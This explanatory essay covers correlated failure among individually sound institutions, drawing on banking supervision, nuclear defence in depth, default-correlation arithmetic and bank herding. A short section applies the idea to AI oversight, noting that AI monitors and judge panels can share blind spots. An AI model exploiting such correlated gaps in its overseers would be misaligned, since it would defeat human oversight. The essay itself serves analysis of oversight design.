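# How individually sound institutions fail together, and what this means for the oversight of AI

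## What it means for sound institutions to fail together

Correlated failure means that several institutions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Economists study it in banks, and engineers study it in power stations and aircraft. In both fields, the difficult case is the one where every part had passed its own inspection. This case also matters for AI because a growing set of people, public bodies and AI models now checks AI systems, and no further check would catch a fault that they all missed.

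Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, raised two objections to the banking supervision maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He made them in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), which he presented to a conference of bank supervisors in Basel.

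He thought the maxim was too ambitious, because an economy can absorb the occasional failed bank. A supervisor who tries to prevent every failure shelters weak banks and reduces the market discipline that would otherwise keep banks careful. Following the maxim may also achieve too little, because some of the ways a bank can make itself sound stop working once all banks use them.

His examples are ordinary banking decisions. A bank that tightens its lending standards in a recession is doing what any examiner would want. If all banks tighten, businesses cannot borrow, the recession deepens, and each bank's existing loans get worse. Selling an asset as its price falls protects one seller, but when everyone sells, the price drops further and buyers disappear. A lender feels safe if it can ask for its money back in a month, but a borrower who relies entirely on such loans may fail if all its lenders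 ask in the same month.

Crockett compared the financial system to an investment portfolio in which each institution is one security. An investor with fifty bonds can absorb one default but would be hurt if twenty lost their value on the same day, so the investor wants to know which bonds tend to fall together. Crockett called this outlook macroprudential. It aims to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble. Microprudential supervision aims to keep each institution from failing, so it gives each one equal and separate attention.

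A microprudential supervisor picks one acceptable chance of insolvency, applies it to every bank, and accepts whatever level of safety results for the system. A macroprudential supervisor starts from the acceptable chance of a general crisis and works back to what each bank must do, which requires judging how closely the banks' troubles are correlated. Crockett noted that the macroprudential method could require either more capital in the system as a whole or less, depending on the size of the banks and how similar their exposures are.

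His colleague Claudio Borio, in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), described the microprudential view as holding that the soundness of each institution is both necessary and sufficient for a sound system. On the macroprudential view, it is neither. Few people discussed the idea until the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which it became common among policymakers. Some of them took it to mean watching the largest banks. Borio, in *Implementing a macroprudential framework* (2010), thought this was a mistake, because institutions too small to matter individually can matter a great deal as a group if their exposures are similar enough. In the American banking crisis of the Great Depression, for example, the largest banks did not cause the turmoil.

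### Common cause and contagion

An institution is *sound* if its chance of failing, considered alone, is acceptably low. A café with little debt and full tables at lunch is sound. Its *position* is whatever its success depends on, such as the factory across the road, whose workers fill the tables. If the factory closes, the café, the newsagent and the barber all lose their customers in the same week. The closure is a *common cause*, a single event that makes several businesses fail directly. *Contagion* is failure that spreads through a link between businesses. For example, the café shuts owing the baker for three months of bread, and the unpaid debt makes the baker shut too, even though the baker never sold bread to anyone at the factory.

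An accountant who checked these shops' books one at a time while the factory was busy would have passed them all. The street still had what economists call systemic fragility, a tendency to stop working as a whole after a shock that each part seemed able to bear.

Borio's 2003 essay argues that in banking, shared exposures have done more harm than contagion, the popular image of a banking crisis. It grants that single failures such as those of Herstatt in 1974 or Barings in 1995 could have spread through payments and loans between banks, but considers them minor compared with crises in which many banks had exposed themselves to the same economic risks. It cites Latin America in the 1980s, the Nordic countries around 1990, Japan, and East Asia in the late 1990s. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, extends the list back to the Great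 Depression and the gold standard before 1914. This is a reading of history by officials of one institution, the BIS, and not a count of cases. The two routes also mix, since banks that lend to one another take on a share of one another's exposures. Still, the pattern these officials describe is hard to explain by contagion alone.

Borio and Crockett give another reason why examining banks one at a time catches so little of this. In a boom, asset prices are high, few borrowers default, and banks set little aside for losses. Risk measured bank by bank therefore looks lowest near the peak, when the shared exposure is greatest.

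### Protections in a row

Engineers knew that single parts would fail, so they put several protections one behind another, an approach called defence in depth. The standard statement of it for nuclear power is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency built on it in 2024 with an addendum for small reactors.

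The scheme has five levels, and each comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant from straying out of normal operation.
2. Control and monitoring systems catch it if it does.
3. Purpose-built safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Staff manage a severe accident that has gone beyond those plans, and try to keep radioactive material inside.
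5. Emergency services outside the plant protect the public from whatever escapes.

Using several levels of protection is appealing because, if their failures are independent, the chances of failure multiply. If each of five levels fails one time in ten, all five fail together one time in 100,000. But if a single event that occurs one time in a thousand disables every level, the chance of total failure rises to slightly over one in a thousand, about a hundred times higher, and improving any one level barely changes it. These numbers are only illustrative, but the agency raises the same concern. It calls the independence of the levels a key element of the scheme and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and knock out the means of coping with it. This is why plants have separate fire zones and keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Independent levels are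 not feasible for some events, such as the sudden rupture of the vessel that holds the reactor core, so designers rely instead on better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the same idea its best-known image by comparing protective layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but unlike those in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

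Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the work, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, such as too few staff, an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure that cannot work, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may lie dormant for years. Reason thought that nearly all accidents combine the two. Latent conditions matter more for correlated failure, because one high-level decision can open holes in several slices.

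The Swiss cheese picture misleads if the reader assumes that the slices are independent. AHRQ's *Swiss cheese model*, an entry by a US health agency, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. The slices there include rules for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room. Suppose someone has mislabelled the scan, the surgeon signs where the scan indicates, and the last check compares the signature with the same scan. All three protections then work as designed, but the surgeon still removes the wrong kidney because they all depend on the same label.

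### The arithmetic of joint failure

How much does likeness cost? Take two institutions with chances of failing p₁ and p₂ over some period. If they are independent, both fail with probability p₁p₂. If they are not, a correction enters:

joint probability = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two failures. The failures are independent when r is zero, and institutions with equal chances of failing always fail together when r is one. The equation is a rearrangement of the usual definition of default correlation in credit risk, given, for instance, in the Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation*.

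If each institution has a 5% chance of failing and r is 0.3, the first term is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The square root is 0.0475, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives 1.425%. The two institutions therefore fail together 1.675% of the time, nearly seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one fails, the chance that the other also fails is about one in three, rather than one in twenty.

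Each institution still fails 5% of the time, so a supervisor who examines them separately cannot see the difference. The chance that at least one of them fails drops from 9.75% to about 8.3%, because the failures now tend to happen together. Correlation therefore means more years without any failure, but if one institution does fail, the other is more likely to fail too.

The error also grows as the institutions get sounder. With r held at 0.3:

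| Chance that each fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if r = 0.3 | How many times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.675% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.307% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.030% | 301 |

Making each institution safer still reduces the chance of joint failure, but by much less than if their failures were independent. In the last row, a tenfold improvement in each institution cuts the joint risk about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected under independence.

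A correlation of 0.3 could come from a common cause or from contagion, and r alone cannot distinguish them, although the remedies differ. The formula is also exact only for a pair. In *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, Babbs and Johnson (1999) took 1,000 borrowers, each with a 5% chance of default and each pair with a correlation of 7.66%, and calculated the probability that 500 or more would default. The default rate and correlation allow any answer from zero to 1.8%. Given the same inputs, the standard commercial models of the time gave between 0.04% and 0.11%. Babbs and Johnson admit that the extremes require contrived patterns of default. Even so, much of the models' apparent precision about disasters came from the shape of distribution their builders had assumed, and there is hardly any data on such rare events to check that assumption.

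A related formula measures what a panel of judges is worth. Suppose k judges estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence and found the upper limits "remarkably low". There is a limit because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each judge but leaves the error they share. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by k gives n = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k). As the panel grows, (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero, so n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r at 0.3, five judges are worth 2.3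 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no panel of any size is worth 3.4.

Real experts can be much more alike than that. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the thirteen equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. This figure is rough because it should strictly be based on the correlation between their errors, and forecasts also agree when they are right.

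The effective number applies when somebody pools the judges' opinions by averaging them or taking a vote. If any single judge can stop the process, the relevant measure is the chance of joint failure, in which all of them miss the same fault.

### Who oversees AI

An overseer of AI is any person, model or body that checks an AI system or its developer and can raise an objection. An overseer fails when it lets through a fault it was there to catch. Its position consists of the assumptions, evidence and tools behind its verdict.

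The developers' own safety teams do much of the checking. They test a model before release, decide which safeguards it needs, and write the safety report that accompanies it. Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, run their own tests, usually with access the developer grants. Several governments have set up technical institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, for the same purpose. The UK institute tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings. Regulators have legal powers that the others lack. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them.

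AI models increasingly do the checking as well. They grade other models' answers, screen requests, and monitor automated agents, in volumes too large for human staff to read. Developers often use several models together, hoping that one will notice what another misses. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes.

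## How spreading each bank's risk can make all banks fail at once

Banks' choices about what to hold partly determine the correlation between them, which the arithmetic of joint failure took as given. Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to property developers. Each fails if its own market has a bad enough year. If they swap half their loans, a poor harvest alone may no longer cause either to fail, and an examiner would rightly consider both safer. But they now hold the same mix of loans, so a year bad enough to make one fail would make the other fail too.

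Spreading money over several assets in this way is called diversification, and before the 2007–08 financial crisis officials mostly saw its benefits. *Diversification and Systemic Risk* (Frey and Hledik, 2018) quotes a 2002 speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who expected properly dispersed risk to make cascades of failures less likely. By 2009 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England was arguing that diversification by individual firms had made the system as a whole less diverse (cited in *Inefficient Diversification*, Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012).

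### A model of the conflict

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models this tension. Each bank divides its money among a small number of assets. Losses on different assets are independent and heavy-tailed, so enormous losses are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. A bank fails when its total losses exceed its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

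If k banks fail in the same period, the cost to society is k to the power s. When s is 1, two failures cost twice as much as one, whether they happen together or ten years apart. When s is 2, two simultaneous failures cost four times as much as one, and five cost twenty-five times as much.

When s is 1, the expected cost is the sum of the banks' individual chances of failing, so the arrangement that is safest for each bank also has the lowest expected cost for society. In the simulations with two banks and two assets, this arrangement has both banks split their money evenly. As s rises, the lowest-cost arrangement shifts so that one bank favours the first asset and the other favours the second. This makes each bank slightly more likely to fail, but makes the two less likely to fail together. Similarly, five banks with three assets all hold the same even mix when s is 1, and their holdings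 diverge as s grows, although with only three assets some banks must still hold assets in common.

Two numbers describe any such arrangement. D is the average distance between the banks, or how much their holdings differ. G is the imbalance, or how unevenly the banking system as a whole has spread its money over the assets. If five banks each hold equal thirds of three assets, D and G are both zero. If all five put everything into the first asset, D is still zero but G is very large. When joint failures are expensive, a regulator would want a high D and a low G. Together, D and G account for over 90% of the variation in the logarithm of expected cost. However, the model itself generated those costs, and nobody has checked the fit against a record of real crises.

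### A small example

An example with two banks and two assets shows the conflict. Each year, each asset has a 4% chance of a severe loss and a 6% chance of a moderate one, independently of the other asset. A severe loss makes a bank fail even if only half its money is in that asset. A moderate loss makes a bank fail if all its money is in that asset, but a bank with half its money in each asset survives unless the other asset also has a loss that year.

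If each bank specialises in a different asset, a moderate or severe loss on that asset makes it fail. Each bank fails 10% of the time, and both fail 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. If both banks split their money evenly between the two assets, they fail when either asset has a severe loss or both have moderate losses. The first has probability 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and the second 0.06², or 0.36%, so each bank fails 8.2% of the time. Because the banks hold the same portfolio, they always fail together.

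| | Specialised banks | Diversified banks |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank fails | 10% | 8.2% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both fail | 1% | 8.2% |
| Expected cost, s = 1 | 0.20 | 0.164 |
| Expected cost, s = 2 | 0.22 | 0.328 |

A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time sees each bank's annual chance of failure fall from 10% to 8.2% and approves, even though years in which both banks fail have become about eight times as common. Diversification lowers the expected cost of failures only if a double failure costs less than 2.5 times as much as a single one, which corresponds to s of about 1.3.

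### The first step away from an even split

Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, reached a similar conclusion using algebra and without assuming heavy tails. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out Wagner's model in detail. The model has two assets with independent returns, each equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. A bank fails if its portfolio's return is below a fixed threshold. The chance that a bank with only one asset fails is q.

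Specialised banks both fail with probability q². Banks that split their money evenly fail together with probability 2q², exactly twice as often. Each pair of returns can be drawn as a point in a square, with the return on one asset along the bottom and the return on the other up the side. Specialised banks both fail when the point lands in a small square in the bottom left corner, where both returns are below the threshold. Diversified banks fail when the average of the two returns is below the threshold, which is a triangle covering that small square and two smaller triangles. In each of these smaller triangles, one asset's return is above the threshold but the other's is low enough to pull the average below it, so one of the specialised banks would have survived.

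With q at 10%, diversification cuts each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 2% but raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 2%. That looks like a very good trade, since full specialisation would be better only if losing both banks at once cost more than eighteen times as much as losing one.

Yet Wagner concludes that full diversification stops being desirable as soon as a systemic crisis has any extra cost. The two statements are compatible because banks can diversify partially. Suppose one bank holds 60% of its money in the first asset and 40% in the second, and the other bank does the reverse. Using the formulas from Cadenas and colleagues, each bank's chance of failing is 2.08%, up from 2% at an even split, while the chance that both fail drops from 2% to 1.67%. Small changes in the proportions near the even split hardly affect each bank's own safety, but they do affect how much the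 banks' holdings overlap. A small enough step away from the even split is therefore worthwhile whenever a double failure is even slightly worse than two separate ones. How far to go depends on the size of the extra cost, and Wagner finds that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

### How much depends on the worst losses

The small example and Wagner's model give very different prices for joint failure, 2.5 and 18, although a specialised bank fails 10% of the time in both. Most of the gap comes from the severe losses. Bouchaud's *Fat Tails and Diversification* distinguishes heavy tails from thin ones by what a very large total loss usually consists of. When tails are heavy, one catastrophic item is enough to explain the loss, whereas when they are thin, many items have to go wrong together, a coincidence that diversification makes rare.

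The example allows a direct check. Keep each asset's total chance of a loss at 10%, and change only how much of that 10% is severe:

| Chance of a severe loss | Diversified banks fail (always together) | How many times as costly as a single failure a joint one must be before specialising is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | no cost is high enough |
| 1% | 2.8% | 10 |
| 2% | 4.6% | 5 |
| 4% | 8.2% | 2.5 |
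| 5% | 10% | 2 |

In the top row, diversification does not make joint failure more likely, since the banks fail together 1% of the time whether they specialise or not. In the bottom row, it does not make the individual bank any safer. If more than half the losses are severe, splitting the money makes each bank less safe, because a severe loss on either part can now make it fail. Ibragimov and Walden's *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* studies this extreme and shows that it can occur even when losses have an upper limit, as long as the range of possible losses is wide enough.

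The interests of banks and society therefore conflict only when tails are heavy enough for a single asset to sink a diversified bank, but not so heavy that diversifying is pointless. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, likewise find that the social harm from banks' diversification depends critically on the probability distribution of the risks. In their model, the best outcome for society has less risk sharing than banks would choose and fewer massive collapses. Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Systemic Risk Shift*, also model heavy-tailed returns but let the assets depend on one another in more varied ways. They too find that diversification at individual institutions leads to systemic risk, and they support the result with real data.

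### Why two failures might cost more than twice one

The argument also requires the cost of bank failures to rise faster than the number of failures. Beale and colleagues build this into their model through the parameter s, while others have tried to derive it. In Wagner's work, the extra cost arises because failed banks sell their assets into the same falling market. Ibragimov and colleagues assume that the financial system takes longer to recover when many intermediaries have failed.

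In Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's model, no harm passes between banks. Depositors keep money in two banks and are risk-averse, so losing both deposits hurts them more than twice as much as losing one. Suppose, in the small example, that a depositor gets 1 back from each bank that survives and nothing from one that fails, and that their satisfaction is the square root of the total they get back. Specialised banks then give an average satisfaction of 1.33 and diversified banks 1.30, so the depositor prefers the specialised banks, even though each fails more often. A depositor who cared only about the average sum would prefer the diversified banks, which return 1.84 on average against 1.80. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi prove that, in general, the conflict disappears when depositors are indifferent to risk.

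These arguments make it plausible that s exceeds 1, but they don't establish by how much. In the example, the better arrangement changes when s is about 1.3, so a regulator who knew only that joint failures were worse could not tell which to prefer.

### When banks owe each other money

So far the banks have had no dealings with each other. Real banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause others to fail. This contagion strengthens the case for diversification, because the surest way to avoid it is to avoid the first failure.

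In the small example, suppose that when exactly one specialised bank fails, its failure causes the other to fail with probability c. At s = 2, the expected cost of specialising becomes 0.22 + 0.54c, which exceeds the diversified banks' 0.328 once c is above 20%. At 40%, specialised banks fail together as often as diversified ones and also have single failures, so diversification is better however much a joint failure costs.

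Frey and Hledik ran this test on a larger scale. They simulated 1,000 random networks of lending among banks, with 500 sets of investment returns for each. A bank failed if its losses exceeded its capital. Its creditors then lost everything they had lent it, and the process repeated until no more banks failed. They defined a crisis as the failure of more than a fifth of the banks. More diversification meant fewer crises in every comparison, even though it made the banks' returns more alike. Typically either a few banks failed or nearly all did, so a few early failures were often enough to bring down the whole network.

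Frey and Hledik conclude that their result casts severe doubt on the policy advice of Wagner and of Beale and colleagues. It does show that the advice is unsafe in a tightly connected system. But they also drew their returns from a bell curve, and the example above suggests that thin tails favour diversification even when banks have no links. In *Correlation and Contagion as Sources of Systemic Risk*, another simulation of an interbank network, the chance of a crisis first rises and then falls as the correlation between banks' assets increases. Making very similar banks somewhat less similar could therefore make a crisis more likely.

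Cadenas and colleagues object on different grounds. They accept that diversified banks fail together more often in Wagner's model, but point out that banks and regulators commonly judge risk by *value at risk*, the loss a portfolio will exceed only with a small, stated probability. To measure this for the whole system, they add the two banks' positions together. If both banks diversify to the same degree, the total contains the same assets as before, so the chance of an overall loss does not change. On this measure, regulators should lower capital requirements for banks that diversify, whereas Wagner's argument implies raising them.

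This result depends largely on adding the two balance sheets together. Adding them lets a profit at one bank cancel a loss at the other, as if the banks had merged, a resemblance that Cadenas and colleagues note themselves. Separate banks don't share profits and losses this way, so the sum leaves out what happens when one fails while the other prospers. The failed bank's depositors have no claim on the survivor, but borrowers can still turn to it.

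### Asking some banks to be less safe

Even where the conflict is real, resolving it means some banks must be less safe than they could be. In the small example, both banks would have to accept a 10% chance of failure when they could have had 8.2%. That is hard to defend to either bank's depositors, and even harder for a supervisor who is legally responsible for only one of the banks.

*Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* (Wagner, 2009) models a great many banks that divide their money between two assets. In this model, a failing bank loses more on the sale of its assets when other banks are failing too. Failures cost the banking sector least overall when banks hold every possible mix of the two assets, with some banks holding only one. A bank with an unusual portfolio may be very risky and still do little damage, since it tends to fail when the others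 are healthy and can afford to buy what it sells.

Left to themselves, banks can end up too similar or too different for this arrangement. A bank that moves towards the average portfolio becomes more like the banks on the other side of the average and less like the few that are more specialised than it is. The move does more harm than good for a specialist, because most other banks are on the other side, but it can do more good than harm for a bank already near the middle. Wagner finds, "perhaps paradoxically", that a regulator should keep specialised banks apart but encourage banks that are already similar to become more so.

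Similarity between banks also has benefits that a model of joint failure leaves out. Wagner describes an earlier model of his in which similar banks run short of cash, or have cash to spare, at the same time. They have less need to borrow from one another, which helps because lending between banks may work badly in a crisis. But similar banks also have less reason to keep cash in reserve and more reason to take risks.

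Data from the 2007–09 crisis offer some support for the benign view. *The two faces of interbank correlation* (Wagner, Schaeck and Silva Buston, 2017) split the correlation between American banks' share prices into a part due to diversification and a part specific to banks. Diversification accounted for much of the correlation, but the part specific to banks was what predicted which banks would fail or become riskier. The 2013 version (Schaeck, Silva Buston and Wagner) also found that banks with more of the diversification part did better during the crisis, though the gains from further diversification shrank quickly as banks got larger. Similarly, *Diversification of Business Activities and Systemic Risk* (Kubitza and Regele, 2018) found that groups selling both life and other insurance contributed less to systemic risk than insurers with a single line of business.

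Such comparisons show that diversified firms can be good members of their system, but it is hard to tell from them how the system would have fared if its members had been less alike, because every bank in the sample went through the same crisis in the same system.

### What a regulator could see

A regulator could calculate D and G from a list of what each bank holds, without predicting any particular crisis. Raykov (2024), in *Decomposing Large Banks' Systemic Trading Losses*, had nearly ideal data for a similar calculation. The Canadian clearing house for derivatives supplied confidential end-of-day positions in 113 futures contracts from 2003 to 2011, covering Canada's six largest banks and others. Raykov measured the overlap between two banks by treating each bank's holdings as an arrow and calculating how closely the two arrows pointed in the same direction.

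When overlap rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, the chance that two of the large banks would both gain or both lose rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, and by up to 22 when the effect of concentrated positions was included. But banks with no assets in common also lost money together. If one bank holds only share futures and another only interest-rate futures, they are far apart as measured by D, yet a surprise rise in interest rates can hurt both. Raykov estimated that a quarter-point tightening by the central bank raised the chance of a shared gain or loss by 27 to 28 percentage points, through its effect on short and long interest rates alone.

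A quarter-point tightening and a standard deviation of overlap are not quite comparable, and a shared trading loss falls far short of a shared failure. The finding still undermines the assumption that different assets are independent. Raykov concludes that banks which reduce their overlap by moving into new assets can end up with *more* closely matched losses. In the small example, a correlation of 0.3 between the specialised banks' failures would raise their chance of failing together from 1% to 3.7%, so specialising would give much less protection than it appeared to.

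Other inputs are harder to get. Frey and Hledik generated their networks at random because regulators in only a few countries, such as Austria, Mexico, Germany and Brazil, had reasonably good data on which banks lent to which. Share prices are public, but they mix the two kinds of correlation that Wagner and colleagues had to separate. The chance of a severe loss is harder still to estimate because, as Babbs and Johnson noted about defaults, extreme events are too rare to reveal the shape of the tail. A regulator who put that chance at 1% in the small example, when it was really 4%, would think diversification worthwhile unless a joint failure cost ten times as much as a single one, but the correct threshold would be 2.5 times.

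## Why separate institutions come to hold the same position

Banks become more alike when they diversify to reduce their own risk, but institutions also have other sensible reasons to do what everyone else is doing. A bank may expect a rescue only if other banks are failing too, and its managers may fear for their careers if they make a mistake that nobody else made. Regulators may also set the same rules for every bank, and all the banks may rely on the same few suppliers.

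### Expecting a rescue

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) uses a model to show how a government can encourage banks to fail together even when it responds sensibly to each crisis. Two banks borrow from insured depositors, and each lends to one of two industries. Their results are independent unless they choose the same industry, in which case they succeed or fail together. A regulator deals with any failures, and the banks that remain open then lend for a second period.

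In an invented example, each bank borrows 100 and fails 10% of the time. Its second period of lending is worth 50 under a capable banker, but outside investors would get only 30 from it because they lack a banker's skills.

If one bank fails, the other buys it. The survivor only has to match the outsiders' price, so it pays 30 for something worth 50 and gains 20. This suits the regulator, because the bank stays in capable hands and the 30 helps repay depositors.

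If both banks fail, no banker is left to buy them. The regulator can sell both to outsiders, which wastes 20 per bank, or keep them open with public money. A rescue means giving up the sale price, so the government must quickly raise another 30 per bank. If raising that money harms the economy by a fifth of the sum, the extra cost is 6 per bank. That is less than 20, so the regulator rescues both.

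The banks can work this out before they lend. If they lend to different industries, each has a 9% chance of surviving alone and gaining 20, and a 1% chance of failing with the other and receiving a rescue worth 50. If they lend to the same industry, they survive or fail together, so each has a 10% chance of a rescue and no chance of surviving alone. Choosing the same industry therefore replaces a 9% chance of gaining 20 with a 9% chance of gaining 50, an average improvement of 2.7. Each bank still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%.

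The regulator could remove the motive by taking a large enough share of any bank it rescues. In the example, a 60% share would reduce the owners' gain from a rescue to 20, no more than they would gain from surviving alone. But owners with a small stake have less reason to run the bank well. If they need more than 40% to stay careful, the regulator cannot take 60%.

It could instead promise to sell failed banks to outsiders, however many fail. If the banks believed the promise, they would choose different industries, and the average cost of failures in the example would drop from 4.0 to 3.2. But if both banks failed anyway, rescuing them would still be cheaper than keeping it, and the banks know that. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

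Small banks have a stronger motive to copy than large ones. If one bank in the example is three times the size of the other, a successful small bank has about 67 left after repaying its depositors. That is too little to buy the large bank for 90, so the small bank gains nothing by being the only survivor. If the small bank fails alone, the large bank buys it cheaply and the small bank's owners get nothing. The small bank is rescued only if it fails at the same time as the large one.

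The large bank would rather choose a different industry from the small one, because the regulator will rescue it whether or not the small bank has failed, and it can pick up a bargain only if the small bank fails and it survives. Since the small bank wants to match the large one and the large one wants to avoid being matched, each chooses an industry at random in the model. With one large and one small bank, the model predicts that the small bank will strongly want to copy the large one, but not that the two will always be alike.

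*Too Correlated to Fail* (Chari, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which many small banks can buy mortgages in New York or Florida. Each state has a 5% chance of a housing collapse, and the two never collapse together. Normally 10% of a state's mortgages default, but 30% do in a collapse. A mortgage that doesn't default returns $1.50 per dollar. If more than 25% of all mortgages in the system default, the government pays off every failed mortgage.

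If every bank splits its money between the states, at most 20% of mortgages default, so there is never a rescue. Now suppose every other bank has bought only in New York. If New York collapses, the government covers the losses, and the remaining bank does equally well whether it diversified or followed the others. If Florida collapses, there is no rescue, and a bank that split its money gets $1.20 per dollar while the others get $1.35. So the bank never gains by diversifying, and on average it loses a little, less than a cent per dollar.

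Chari concludes that limiting the size of banks would not solve the problem, because many small banks with the same portfolio create the same pressure for a rescue as one large bank. But in his example the prospect of rescue makes herding possible, not inevitable, since there is also an outcome in which all banks diversify and none has a reason to change.

Good evidence supports the first half of the argument, that governments treat joint failures more gently. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of 33 systemic crises between 1977 and 2002, in which governments commonly issued blanket guarantees and very rarely liquidated banks. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution. Brown and Dinc studied large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments took longer to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were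 also weak.

The evidence that banks become alike in order to benefit from rescues is weaker. A study by Jain and Gupta found that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, as the model predicts for small banks. But the study tested whether one group's lending helped to predict another's, so it cannot rule out that regional banks followed because they thought the large banks knew more about the borrowers. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence links rescue policies to herding. They also note that banks have a reason to differ, because lending to the same borrowers increases competition and reduces their profits.

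### Making the same mistake as everyone else

Stock analysts and fund managers also follow one another, although few of them can expect a government rescue. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein offered an explanation in 1990, based on how employers judge managers. In their model, only some managers are able, and nobody knows which ones, including the managers themselves. Able managers all see the same information about an investment, so they tend to agree, while the others see only noise. Employers therefore take disagreement with a colleague as evidence that a manager is less able, whoever turns out to be right.

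Suppose there are two managers, Anna and Ben, each as likely to be able as not. Able managers share one forecast, which is right 80% of the time, and the others do no better than a coin toss. If an employer assumes that both acted on their own analysis, the results change the employer's opinion of Ben as follows:

| Result | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Ben right, Anna wrong | 53% |
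| Both wrong | 46% |
| Ben wrong, Anna right | 13% |

Ben loses far more standing by being wrong alone than by being wrong with Anna. Suppose Anna chooses first and Ben's analysis disagrees with hers. The two analyses are equally likely to be right. The employer will on average think there is a 33% chance that Ben is able if he follows his own analysis, and a 56% chance if he copies Anna. An employer who knew that Ben always copied would learn nothing from his choice and would stay at 50%, which is still higher than 33%. So Ben copies Anna, and nobody acts on his information.

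Raghuram Rajan applied a related idea to bank lending in 1994. As Acharya and Yorulmazer describe his model, managers hide bad loans by giving borrowers more time or lending them more money. When a shock hits all borrowers, poor results do less damage to a manager's reputation in the market, so banks admit their losses and tighten credit together. All the banks restrict lending at once, as in Crockett's recession, but here the timing depends on managers' concern for their reputations. Rajan found the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s consistent with the model.

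The clearest evidence for the career motive comes from stock analysts, whose individual forecasts are on record, and it is much more direct than any study of bank lending. In 2000, Hong, Kubik and Solomon reported that inexperienced American analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. These findings don't show how much the same motive affects a bank's loans, which committees approve and which may take years to go bad. Acharya and Yorulmazer regard it as an open question how much reputation matters relative to expected rescue.

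### Following the same rules

Regulation can give every bank the same reason to buy the same assets. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from several countries that agrees on standards, told international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The risk weight was 100% for a loan to a company, 50% for an ordinary home mortgage, and zero for the government debt of most rich countries. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital to lend $100 to a company, $4 to hold $100 of mortgages, and none to hold that government debt.

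Mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the payments from a pool of mortgages, could require even less capital than mortgages. From 2001, American banks needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these securities with one of the top two credit ratings. The same capital could support two and a half times as much in highly rated securities as in mortgages. This was sensible if the ratings were right, because holders of the highly rated securities were first in line for payment. But every bank faced the same rules, so they all had a reason to buy the same securities.

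Rules based on risk models can also make banks sell at the same time. Suppose a bank's value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed only rarely, is 10 million, the most the rules allow. If prices start to swing twice as widely, the same holdings have a value at risk of 20 million, and the bank has to sell half of them. Other banks with similar holdings and models reach their limits at about the same time.

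In 2001, when the Basel Committee was drafting its second set of rules, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and several co-authors pointed out that risk models treated price swings as though they came from outside the market, when they came partly from the trades of the people using the models. They warned that rules based on such models could cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened.

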